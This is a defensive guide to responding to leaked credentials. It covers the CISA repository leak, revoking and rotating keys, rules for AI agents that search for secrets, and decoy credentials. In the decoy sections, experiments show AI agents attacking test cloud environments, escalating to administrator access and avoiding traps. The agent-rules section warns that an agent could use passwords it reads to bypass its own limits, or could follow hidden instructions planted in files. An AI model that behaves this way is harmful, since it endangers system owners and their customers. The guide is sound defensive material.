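People often leave out the last group. In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, malicious software packages searched the machines of everyone who installed them and collected the secrets they found. GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets in the data stolen from 6,943 machines, and at least 3,760 of them still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files, build output and the stored data of programming tools. About 59% of the machines were build machines rather than personal computers.

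These machines had all installed a malicious package, so they may not be typical. Still, an employee who tries to clean up a leak by deleting the key from one settings file could easily leave seven copies behind, while revoking the key disables all eight at once.

During the search, somebody should record each secret's location and type, the date it first appeared there, and the systems that use it. The record should not contain the secrets themselves, because that would collect the organisation's working passwords in one document.

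### Rank findings by what each secret opens

A large organisation may find thousands of exposed secrets, too many to replace on the first day. It should rank them by what a stranger could do with each one and how many people can read it. A key that can change the live website or read customers' records should be replaced before one that can only fetch weather forecasts. If two keys have the same powers, one that anyone can read should be replaced before one that only staff can read.

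Many teams instead start with the secrets that a scanner has confirmed to work. This is a sensible start, but GitGuardian found that about 46% of the secrets it rates as critical have no issuer test, so the scanner can't automatically check with the issuing service whether they work. Marit's database password would be in this group because no outside company issued it. Someone would have to try it on her database to tell whether it works, so a team that dealt only with confirmed secrets would never reach it.

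Some confirmed secrets don't need urgent action. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of working secrets are inherently low-impact, for example because they give access only to a test system.

Owners may not know what their keys can do. Demir and colleagues found a GitHub key belonging to a developer of software for radio transmitters, which many manufacturers use in drones and toys. The developer first told them that the key could only read public code, but then checked and found that it had full access. A stranger could have used it to alter the software before it reached the manufacturers. Whoever ranks the findings should therefore look up each key's permissions with the service that issued it.

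Pellow Boats' list is short. The last two rows are additional findings from Marit's search.

| Secret | Who can read it | What it opens | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database password in the public history | Anyone | Every customer's bookings | Now |
| Email key in the calendar script | Every visitor to the site | Sending email as Pellow Boats | Now |
| Key for a weather service, in an old chat | Marit and the owner | Free forecasts | This week |
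| Map identifier in a web page | Every visitor to the site | Nothing; it identifies the site | Leave it, but check its limits |

### Replace the secret, then revoke it

The safest way to avoid an outage is to let both the old and new secrets work for a short time. Marit can create a second account on her database with a long random password. She puts the new password in a private settings file on the server, switches the booking program to it and makes a test booking. If the booking arrives, she disables the old account. This might take her ten minutes.

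If the system allows it, disabling the old secret is better than deleting it. If a forgotten program then stops working, she will know what it depended on and can give it a new secret of its own. She should re-enable the old secret only if nobody outside could have read it, so the database password should stay disabled.

Some systems accept only one password at a time, so setting a new one also revokes the old one. Every program that uses the password has to switch to the new one at the same time, which requires a list of those programs and usually a short planned interruption.

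Revoking a key may not end access already gained with it. Many services exchange a key for a session, a temporary pass that keeps working after the key is revoked. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises blocking sessions that began before the response to the leak and keeping the block in place for 36 hours.

### When to revoke at once

Published advice differs on how soon to revoke a leaked secret. GitGuardian's *What to do if you expose a secret* makes replacement the sixth step, after finding out what the secret opens, checking the logs and working out what will break. But GitGuardian's *Leaks remediation*, written for people whose secrets have appeared on public GitHub, puts revocation first and allows about three minutes for it. GitHub and Truffle Security also put revocation first.

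Revoking a secret before investigating the leak makes sense when the secret is public, because strangers can use it until it is revoked. If only six colleagues could read it in a chat, taking an hour first to find out what depends on it adds little danger and may prevent an outage.

The choice comes down to a comparison. Let q be the chance that somebody misuses the secret while the owner prepares a replacement, D the damage this would do, and C the cost of the outage from revoking immediately. The owner should revoke at once if

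qD > C

Suppose replacing a key will take four hours, and revoking it before then would cause an outage costing £500 an hour, or £2,000 in total. If misuse could cause £100,000 of damage, immediate revocation is worthwhile when the chance of misuse in those four hours is above 2%. The chance is probably higher than that for a working key to customer data posted on public GitHub, since scanners arrive within minutes, and probably lower for the key in the colleagues' chat.

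Nobody can measure q precisely during an incident, so an organisation should decide beforehand when to revoke a secret. A reasonable rule is to revoke it immediately if it is public and gives access to personal data, money or administrators' controls, or if the logs show a stranger has used it. The main exception is a system whose failure could injure someone, such as one a hospital needs for treatment. In that case, the owner should first restrict the secret, for example by accepting it only from the hospital's own network, and then replace it as fast as possible.

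The two other boat-hire firms copied Marit's calendar script, and if they left her email key in it, revoking the key will stop their confirmations as well as hers. She should phone them, but she shouldn't wait for them to finish their changes before revoking the key, because anyone who views the calendar can send email in Pellow's name.

### Check the logs, then clean the history

The log search should begin on the day the secret first became readable, which may be long before anyone found it. Marit's database password has been public since June of the previous year. If her database keeps only 30 days of logs, she can't check the earlier months and has to treat an intrusion during them as possible, even if the search finds nothing.

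The owner can first look for use of the secret from unfamiliar addresses or at unusual times, and then for anything an intruder might have left behind to get back in, such as a new account or key. AWS recommends checking for such leftover access and considering whether the intruder changed or deleted data, which the owner may need to restore from a backup. According to GitHub's *Respond to a security incident*, the GitHub audit log records new tokens, changes to permissions and repositories switched between private and public.

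Evidence of a leak has to be kept until someone has read it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends revoking the secret first, then preserving the relevant logs and saved changes before deleting anything. It also recommends restricting who can read this material, because it still contains the secret.

Cleaning the repository's history is the last step and is often unnecessary. GitHub points out that revoking the secret may be enough, and that rewriting the history has drawbacks. It can disrupt colleagues' unfinished work, and a colleague who uploads an old copy can put the secret back. It can also draw attention to the secret, because anyone with an earlier copy can compare the two versions and see what the owner removed.

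Rewriting the history is worthwhile if it contains material that nobody can revoke, such as customers' names or a map of the internal network. It may also save time if scanners keep raising alerts about a revoked secret. Marit's history contains one revoked password, so she doesn't need to rewrite it.

### The CISA contractor's repository

CISA itself had to carry out this procedure publicly in May 2026. On 13 November 2025, a contractor who administered its software development systems had created a public repository called "Private-CISA" on a personal GitHub account.

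GitGuardian's *How we got a CISA GitHub leak taken down in 26 hours* (2026) puts the leaked data at 844 megabytes, including old versions. The data included passwords, private keys, backups, and documents that showed how CISA builds and runs its software. According to Krebs on Security, one file had administrators' keys to three accounts on GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work. Another listed usernames and passwords for dozens of internal systems. Many of the passwords were just the system's name followed by the year, so a stranger who saw a few could have guessed others.

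GitHub's default block on publishing secrets should have stopped at least some of the leak, but the repository's records showed that the contractor had switched it off. Philippe Caturegli, a security consultant who examined the files, suspected that the contractor was using the repository to copy work between an office laptop and a home computer.

GitGuardian's automatic monitoring found the secrets and had sent nine warning emails by 13 May. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that CISA ignored them, but GitGuardian says it sent them to the contractor who had made the changes, so CISA may never have seen them. On 14 May the GitGuardian researcher Guillaume Valadon recognised how serious the leak was and reported it through an official channel for software flaws, but received only an automatic acknowledgement. The next day he contacted the journalist Brian Krebs, who alerted CISA, and the repository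 went offline that evening.

It had been public for 183 days, but some of the secrets were added later. Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the most serious ones seem to have appeared in late April. He also said attackers watch the same public feed of GitHub changes that his company does, so others had probably noticed the secrets.

Taking down the repository did not disable the keys. The GovCloud keys worked for about another 48 hours. A different key, which gave access to all the code in one of CISA's GitHub organisations, still worked on 20 May, five days after the takedown. Ayrey reports in *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported* that this key had stopped working by 21 May but some others still worked. His team also reconstructed the repository after it went offline.

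According to CISA's own account, published in July, the agency saved a copy of the repository for analysis, took its development systems offline to limit the damage, began resetting credentials and removed the contractor's access. It then replaced every credential in every environment that the contractor had administered, including those that had not leaked. This was sensible because nobody could be sure that the repository held everything the contractor had copied.

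CISA gave two reasons for the delay. It had no written plan for a leak involving GitHub or cloud services and had to draft one during the incident. Its systems were also connected to those of other agencies and companies, which made keys slow to replace. Ayrey counted more than ten separate replacement procedures across at least six suppliers.

CISA concluded from its logs that nobody had used the leaked credentials outside its own environments. This can't be literally true, because both Caturegli and Ayrey's team had tested some of them from outside to see whether they worked. CISA may have meant that it found no malicious use. It also found that no customer or mission data had been exposed, and no published evidence contradicts this.

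In GitGuardian (2026), Valadon advises teams to write the plan before a leak happens. It should state who revokes each kind of key, who contacts GitHub and who checks the old versions of files as well as the current ones. He also recommends practising a replacement in advance. A team could replace one important secret every few months, during working hours, and time how long it takes. If a system breaks, the team should add it to the list of systems that use the secret.

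### Checks before code is uploaded

A scanner can check code for secrets on the developer's machine when they save a change, and again on the hosting service when the change is uploaded. GitHub runs the upload check by default and reports that it blocks several secrets every minute, though many others still get through.

Both checks save a lot of work, because a secret that never leaves the machine doesn't need an emergency replacement. But they catch only secrets the scanner recognises, and developers can often bypass them. An organisation that manages its code on GitHub can stop staff from switching off the upload check, as the technology editor James Wilson pointed out after the CISA leak. His co-host Adam Boileau doubted that any technical control could have prevented that leak, because it happened on a personal account.

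Boileau is right that an organisation can't configure someone else's account, but it can control its own machines. CISA has since restricted uploads to public repositories from the computers it manages, while still letting developers download code. This would make the contractor's method harder to repeat, although a determined employee could still move files another way. Giving staff an approved way to work from home would remove their reason to move files like this.

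Websites need another check after the build, because build tools can copy private settings into public files. Several organisations blamed this for their leaks when they replied to Demir and colleagues. Some had assumed that only settings with a particular label would become public, but an extra component had overridden this rule. The researchers recommend scanning the finished files and stopping publication if the scan finds a key. They also recommend listing explicitly which settings may become public and treating all others as secret.

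One developer had scrambled the keys so that scanners wouldn't flag them, which stopped the warnings but didn't protect the keys.

### Automatic revocation by the issuer

Some companies revoke keys they issued when they find them in public. GitHub helps by scanning public code for the key formats that issuers have registered with it and notifying the issuer of any match. Truffle Security found that AWS keys leaked on GitHub were about four times as likely to have been revoked as those leaked on GitLab or Bitbucket. The users of the three services may differ in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the notifications help.

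An issuer doesn't know what a key is used for, so it has to weigh the danger of misuse against the risk of breaking a customer's business. AWS blocks an exposed key from certain actions and tries to leave the customer's normal work running. The owner still has to replace the key, because a thief can use it for anything AWS still allows.

An organisation can set a stricter rule for its own keys. The Ministry of Justice's *IAM exposed credential response* describes a system that disables an exposed AWS key automatically, so this step doesn't have to wait for an engineer, even at night. The system then calls an engineer, who confirms that the key is off, finds out how it leaked and replaces anything else the same user could access.

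Truffle Security built a demonstration that revoked a GitHub token 12 seconds after somebody uploaded it, faster than any scanner the company had observed. But this was a single demonstration, with a token that GitHub lets programs revoke. Many issuers don't offer this, and a database password like Marit's has no outside issuer.

### Secret stores and narrow permissions

A secret store, also called a vault, is a system that holds secrets and gives each one only to the people and programs with permission to use it. The code contains the secret's name instead of its value, and the program gets the value from the store when it runs. If a secret leaks, the owner changes it in one place. The store also records who requested each secret, which helps with the log search.

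A secrets store can't control what happens to a secret after a program or person retrieves it. The program may print it in an error message, or an employee may paste it into a chat. GitGuardian suspects that such leaks are common, because few of the secrets it finds in chats and tickets also appear in its customers' code. The store also needs strong protection, since an intruder who gets into it could take every secret in it.

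Narrow permissions limit the damage when a secret leaks. Marit's old password gave full control of the database. The new account could be limited to looking up, adding and changing bookings, which is what the booking program does. A thief could still read customers' details, but couldn't delete the database or create new accounts. Pellow should also have separate secrets for testing and the live site, so a careless test doesn't expose real customers.

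Even a very limited key can cause trouble. One organisation told Demir and colleagues that it had deliberately published an AWS key that could only add records to one data stream. A stranger could use the key to submit junk and run up costs, but the organisation had decided to accept and monitor that risk. This choice is defensible if the permissions are as narrow as the owner believes, but several others who gave similar explanations were wrong about theirs.

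### How a build system proves its identity

The best replacement for a long-lived secret is often no stored secret at all. A build machine that publishes a website used to need a permanent key to the company's cloud account, and anyone who copied the key could use it until somebody revoked it. Many build services and cloud companies now support a different arrangement:

1. The website's owner gives the cloud company a rule. It might allow builds from the main branch of one named repository to update the website and do nothing else.
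2. When a build starts, the build service issues it a signed statement that identifies the repository and branch it comes from. The statement expires within minutes.
3. The build sends the statement to the cloud company and asks for access.
4. The cloud company uses the build service's public key to check that the signature is genuine. It also checks that the statement is current, was meant for it and matches the owner's rule.
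5. If everything matches, the cloud company issues a token that permits only the listed actions and expires after, say, an hour.

The build service's signing key never leaves the build service, and the owner has no permanent key to paste into code or chat. GitGuardian recommends SPIFFE, a public standard that applies the same idea to programs on an organisation's own machines. Each program receives proof of its identity and uses it to get short-lived access to other services.

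The benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose a permanent key leaks, the owner finds it after five days and revokes it two days later. A thief could have used it for

(5 + 2) × 24 = 168 hours

A one-hour token would have worked for at most one hour after it leaked, even if nobody noticed. If it leaked 20 minutes after the cloud company issued it, it would have worked for another 40 minutes. A key that the owner replaces every 90 days would work for 45 days on average after an unnoticed leak.

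A token that lasts an hour is still useful to an attacker whose scanner finds it in five minutes. If the token can create accounts, the attacker can set up access that outlasts it, so short-lived credentials need narrow permissions too. The rule in the first step also has to be specific, because if it trusted every repository on the build service, a stranger could start a build there and get a token. Someone who can change the code in the approved repository may be able to get a new token whenever they like, so each change needs a second person's approval.

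Older databases and many small services accept only passwords or permanent keys. For these, the next best choice is a secret store that replaces the secret automatically. Long-lived secrets remain very common. Among customers of GitGuardian's tool for managing such credentials, 60.4% of the problems it flagged were secrets overdue for replacement.

### Rules for using an AI agent

An AI agent can do much of the searching and ranking, and can trace which programs use each secret. But the agent sees an organisation's working passwords as it does this, so it could cause a new leak. Three rules reduce this risk.

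**The agent should have read-only access.** It needs to read code, tickets and settings, but it shouldn't be able to change them, publish anything or log in to the systems that the secrets open. An agent that reads an administrator's password could use it to get around the limits on its own account, so it should run on a separate machine that can't connect to those systems or to the open internet, except to reach the model it needs. This also helps if someone has hidden malicious instructions in a file the agent reads.

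The owner should test these restrictions with a fake secret. An exercise in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* checks whether a ban on one tool also covers the other ways an agent can read a file. The reader puts a made-up value in a file, forbids the agent to open it, and confirms that the agent's file-reading tool cannot open it. The reader then asks the agent to run a short program that opens the same file, first without a sandbox, which restricts what programs can reach, and then with one.

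**A scanner can mask secrets before the agent sees them.** In 75.8% of the leaking skills that Chen and colleagues found, secrets leaked through printed text. A scanner on the organisation's own machine can replace each secret with a label, such as "database password 14", before the agent reads the file. The agent can still trace where that password appears and which programs use it, and a person can look up the real value if necessary. The agent's reports and saved sessions will contain only the labels.

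Masking works only for secrets that the scanner recognises, and the scanner would probably miss "kayaks2024". To find passwords like that one, an organisation can have a small model on its own machines read the unmasked files first. It should still restrict access to the agent's session records and delete them once the work is finished. If a secret appears in those records, the handbook advises stopping the task and revoking the secret before doing anything else.

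**A person should confirm each change.** GitGuardian recommends manual approval before an agent does anything that affects live systems, databases or software releases. A request to revoke a secret should identify it by its label and include the programs that depend on it and whether a replacement is already working. The approver should be responsible for the affected system, because someone who doesn't know the system would struggle to judge the request.

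The Ministry of Justice's automatic system is consistent with this rule because it follows a fixed procedure that people agreed on in advance and takes one step that an engineer can reverse. An agent decides what to do next, and it might revoke the wrong key or delete an account that a payment system needs. If it finds a dangerous secret exposed in public at night, it can alert the engineer on call or pass the finding to a fixed program that disables that kind of key.

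## Noticing when an exposed key or server is used

Marit will probably miss something when she searches for secrets, as the scanners and the AI model did in Gorijala's test. An owner who misses a secret can still notice when a stranger uses it, but many don't, including two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into by accident.

### What access logs show

An access log records the requests a service receives. In an experiment with planted Amazon keys, Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* recorded the time of each attempt to use a key, the sender's network address, the program that sent the request and the action requested. Ordinary logs contain similar details. A single entry rarely proves anything, so the owner has to compare it with how the key is normally used.

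| Sign | Normal for Pellow Boats | Entry to check | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| New place | Only Pellow's server uses the email key | A request with that key from a hosting company abroad | Marit has moved the site |
| New purpose | The booking program looks up one booking at a time | A request for every booking the company has ever taken | The owner wants annual figures |
| Use after long silence | Nothing has used the weather key since last summer | Forty requests in one night | A seasonal page is live again |

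A request from an unfamiliar address is a useful sign of misuse only if a key's legitimate requests come from few addresses. While the email key was in the calendar script, every visitor's browser could use it, so an unfamiliar address didn't indicate misuse. Moving the key to the server also makes misuse easier to notice, because legitimate requests then come only from the server.

A key being used for a new purpose often shows up as a sudden burst of requests to list everything in an account. The security company Sysdig, which studied an intrusion that began with exposed Amazon keys, recommends watching for this. According to Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes*, the attacker gained administrator powers in under 10 minutes and took over 19 identities in the victim's cloud. An owner who watched only the leaked keys would have missed much of this.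 The attacker's code also tried to reach accounts with made-up numbers, which Sysdig considers a sign that AI wrote the code. Such requests fail, so it is worth logging failed requests too.

Many leaked keys belong to accounts that are barely used, where almost any activity is suspicious. Truffle Security (2026) examined Amazon accounts behind leaked keys that still worked and found that median spending in July was three cents, though nine accounts spent over $10,000. Among the accounts whose settings the company could read, only 9.5% had a budget alert. A budget alert detects a thief who runs up charges, but not one who copies a customer list, which costs almost nothing.

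cloudmagazin (2026) reports that intruders spent a median of 14 days inside a network in 2025, up from 11 the year before, so a week of logs would often miss how the intruder got in.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake secret that gives no access and raises an alarm when someone tries it. Security staff also call it a honeytoken or a canary. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* defines a honeytoken as data whose only purpose is to alert its owner. No program or employee needs a decoy credential, so nobody has a legitimate reason to try it.

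The idea is older than AI agents. According to *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating decoys, Spitzner formalised it for fake accounts, files, database records and credentials. Juels and Rivest applied it to password databases by adding fake passwords that would reveal a theft when somebody used them. The software company Atlassian had built a system for deploying decoy Amazon keys in large numbers by 2018, which Bourke and Grzelak (2018), in *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens*, describe. Atlassian explains how the alarm works:

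1. The owner creates a key at a real service and makes sure it can't do anything there.
2. The owner records where the key will be stored and who is responsible for it.
3. The owner leaves the key in that one place, under an inviting name.
4. A thief finds the key and tries it. The service refuses the request but logs it.
5. A program that watches the log looks up the key's record and alerts the owner.

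In Atlassian's example, the owner stores the decoy in an account with an outside supplier. Marit could leave one in Pellow's account with the email company. An alarm would then suggest a break-in at the email company, whose logs she can't read.

An alarm proves that some person or program obtained the decoy and tried it. It doesn't identify them or show what else they took, and it shows where they found the decoy only if the owner stored it in one place.

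The absence of an alarm proves much less, because a thief may use a real key first. Suppose a thief finds one valuable key among d decoys and tries them all in random order. The chance that a decoy comes first is

d / (d + 1)

If a thief picks one key at random from a group containing one real key, the chance of picking a decoy is 50% with one decoy, 75% with three and 90% with nine. But a thief who can tell from the surrounding code which key is real won't choose at random, and AI agents are good at reading that code.

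### How quickly strangers try a planted key

CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) reports on five days of observing decoy Amazon keys in May 2026, on a system resembling those that run AI applications. Six separate attack set-ups collected keys and tested them on Amazon's service, in most cases less than 90 seconds after collecting them. This doesn't include the time spent searching for the server.

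Entro Security also saw the first attempts to use its planted keys within minutes. The keys worked, but only for certain services. Using working keys let the company study what the thieves wanted, but carried more risk than using a decoy that opens nothing.

In an earlier experiment, the SANS Internet Storm Center posted decoy Amazon keys on GitHub, and strangers tried them within minutes. Almost all the attempts came from one company, and the experimenter got so many alerts that they turned the alerts off. The owner of a decoy in public code therefore learns little from it except that scanners exist. A decoy in a private settings file is far more informative, because anyone who tries it has probably got past some other protection.

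### Whether AI agents take decoys

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested small AI models in an isolated laboratory. Each model attacked a fictional service and succeeded if it exported protected records with a genuine key. In the first trial, a debug page leaked the key and the decoys were elsewhere on the service. In both sessions with decoys, the model took the leaked key, exported the records in six requests and never touched a decoy.

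For the main experiment, Ghifiardi put the decoy where the leak had been. Another model made 20 attempts under each of three conditions.

| What the debug page did | Attempts that exported the records | Attempts in which the service cut off the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nothing, because Ghifiardi had removed it | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gave out a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

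The attempts were paired, and in all 20 pairs the model succeeded against the leaking page and failed against the decoy. If the change made no difference, the probability of such a one-sided result in either direction would be

2 × (1/2)²⁰ ≈ 0.000002

The decoy identified the attacker so that the service could block it, but it prevented nothing beyond what removing the page had already prevented. The models were small and their instructions told them where to look, so the 19 out of 20 result may not apply to an agent exploring an unfamiliar system.

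Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, has tested stronger models. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, reports 951 attacks by ten leading models on a test Amazon environment. Agents that gained administrator access took 14 minutes on average. In 95.9% of those runs, a decoy triggered an alert before the agent's first critical action. The median warning time was eight minutes. Cox (2026), in *Context bombs*, reports that in 152 further runs with five models, no agent completed an attack without setting off a decoy.

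Cox calls eight minutes an uncomfortably short time to respond. If Marit checks her phone once an hour, she has a 13% chance (8/60) of seeing an alarm within eight minutes. An automatic response would help. Ghifiardi connected a decoy login page to a program that blocks anyone who uses the page. In a single run, the service refused an attacker's next request about 0.3 seconds after the attacker began to log in, even though the attacker also had a valid key. All 100 of a legitimate user's requests went through.

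An alarm does very little to stop an attack unless it triggers a response. In Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), agents that faced standard decoys still reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs. When the company added traps that mislead agents or waste their time, they did so in only 13 of 70. OpenAI's Astra model still succeeded in eight of its ten runs, and Tracebit concedes that more capable models are harder to deceive.

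### False alarms and attackers who avoid decoys

A company's own secret scanner may set off a decoy key, because some scanners test every key they find. Suppose Marit's scanner does this once a month, while a real intruder tries the decoy once in five years. She would get 60 false alarms for every real one and would soon stop checking them. If she filters out the scanner's attempts during its scheduled run, she might get only one false alarm in five years, and half her alarms would be real.

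Legitimate AI agents are harder to filter out. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, an agent had the correct key in its instructions but opened the debug page, used the decoy it found there instead, and was blocked. Tracebit argues that any agent that touches a decoy is worth investigating, whoever runs it, because it may have too much access or be following an attacker's hidden instructions. This works well for a company's own agents but less well for a customer's, since blocking a customer's agent could lose the customer. Ghifiardi recommends treating decoy use as strong but not conclusive evidence and choosing a response that is easy to reverse, such as a 15-minute block.

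Attackers may also learn to avoid decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites research in which attacking agents skip machines they suspect are traps. Tracebit accepts that AI can quickly spot decoys that don't fit their surroundings. Owners can make decoys resemble the real secrets nearby, but a careful enough attacker may still tell them apart.

An attacking agent that avoids everything suspicious also avoids real keys, which makes its attack less likely to succeed. When Tracebit told agents that decoys might be present, the rate of complete takeovers fell from 20% to 3%. In its later study, a planted report falsely described real targets as decoys, and successful runs by four models fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar argument at the Black Hat security conference.

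Both results come from a company that sells decoys. An attacker can also tell an agent to ignore such warnings. If an attacker recognises the decoy and uses the real key, the decoy raises no alarm, so decoys can't replace the logs.

### Warnings from outsiders

cloudmagazin reports that companies were the first to discover their own breach in only 52% of cases. In many of the others, somebody outside must have known first, but that person may have had trouble telling the company. EFF, an American digital rights group, says that researchers too often find no clear way to report a flaw. Four arrangements make it easier:

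- **A published contact.** The address should be on the website, in the security.txt file and in every public repository. It should belong to the company, so that it still works after an employee leaves.
- **A mailbox that somebody reads.** Warnings from the companies that issue keys should go there too. Demir and colleagues note that Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure disable leaked keys, notify the owners, or do both. MIND reports that AWS had restricted 929 users after finding their keys exposed, but the keys still worked because nobody had followed up.
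- **Someone entitled to revoke at night.** At Pellow Boats, the owner needs written instructions for disabling each key and taking the site offline when Marit is away.
- **A promise not to punish good-faith reports.** Lawfare interviewed researchers and found that legal risks are serious and commonplace in their work. Some may therefore say nothing unless the company has promised not to take action against them.

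Some reports now come from AI agents. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier on Security, September 2026) includes a message about website sign-up forms from a sender who claimed to be an autonomous AI agent. The recipient can check a report without knowing who wrote it. If someone reports a key on line 40 of a public file, Marit can open her own repository and look. She shouldn't follow links in the message, since it could be a trick.

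### Whether a finder may try the key

In the UK, trying a found key without permission is probably a crime. Under the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by making a computer do anything while intending to gain access they know is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Under section 17, access is unauthorised if the person has neither the right to control it nor consent from someone who does.

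The attempt doesn't have to succeed, so trying a revoked key or a decoy could also be an offence. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Computer Misuse Act*, says that the person must know the access is unauthorised and that recklessness isn't enough. Somebody who reads a key on an ordinary public page can reasonably say they didn't know this was unauthorised, but they can't reasonably say that about logging in with another company's key.

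The offence has no exception for research. Prosecutors consider the public interest, including the damage done and whether the main motive was money, but a finder cannot be sure of avoiding prosecution. The government promised a legal defence for researchers in December 2025 and plans to include it in its National Security Bill. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, the proposals in May covered only scanning, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw. They could not try a key to see whether it worked. Only accredited British nationals would qualify, and about 300 people held the accreditation.

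American law also prohibits access without authorisation, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, a charging policy dated May 2022, directs federal prosecutors to decline cases of good-faith security research. The researcher must be acting solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, and must take care to avoid harm. A single harmless request to check a key might qualify, but downloading a customer database almost certainly would not.

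A defendant cannot enforce the policy in court. Park and Albert (2024), in *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, explain that the system's owner may also sue a finder. State laws may apply too.

Being paid for a report doesn't guarantee legal safety either. Leon and Ayrey describe two people who used an Amazon key from GitHub to download Uber's backups in 2016 and requested $100,000. Uber paid them through its reward scheme, but a court still convicted them. They had kept a copy of the data after Uber asked them to delete it, so their case is weak evidence of what would happen to someone who makes one harmless check.

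A finder in either country is safest reporting where the key is without trying it. Owners often demand proof that a report is genuine, which pushes finders towards trying the key. Such proof is unnecessary for a leaked key, because the owner can lawfully test it in a minute. Pellow's security page should therefore ask only for the key's location. The page could also consent to specific tests of Pellow's own systems, but it can't consent to tests of the email company's.

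### The first hour after an alarm

Suppose Marit has left a decoy in the private settings file on the live booking server, next to the real database password and email key. The decoy's alarm reaches her phone at 22:40 on a Saturday.

1. **22:40: Identify the decoy.** Its record shows that the only copy was on the booking server. Marit checks whether her scanner or an AI agent was running, and whether a finder has written to the security mailbox. She finds no explanation within five minutes, so she treats the alarm as an intrusion.
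2. **22:45: Cut off the server.** She blocks all traffic to and from it at the firewall but leaves it running, because switching it off could destroy evidence. Pellow may lose a few late bookings.
3. **22:50: Revoke the real secrets from the same file.** Whoever read the decoy could read them too, and the email key works from anywhere. The site is already offline, so revoking them causes little further disruption. She works from her laptop and doesn't put the replacements on the server, where the intruder might read them.
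4. **23:00: Save the logs.** She copies the records from the server, the database and the email company to a place that the server can't reach.
5. **23:10: Look for misuse of the real secrets.** She searches for new places, new purposes and use after long silence, starting well before the alarm, since the intruder may have arrived days earlier.
6. **23:30: Call the owner.** They write down what they know and when they learned it. If the intruder may have reached customers' details, they prepare to report the breach within the 72-hour limit. The site stays offline until Marit has rebuilt it on a clean server with new secrets and a new decoy.
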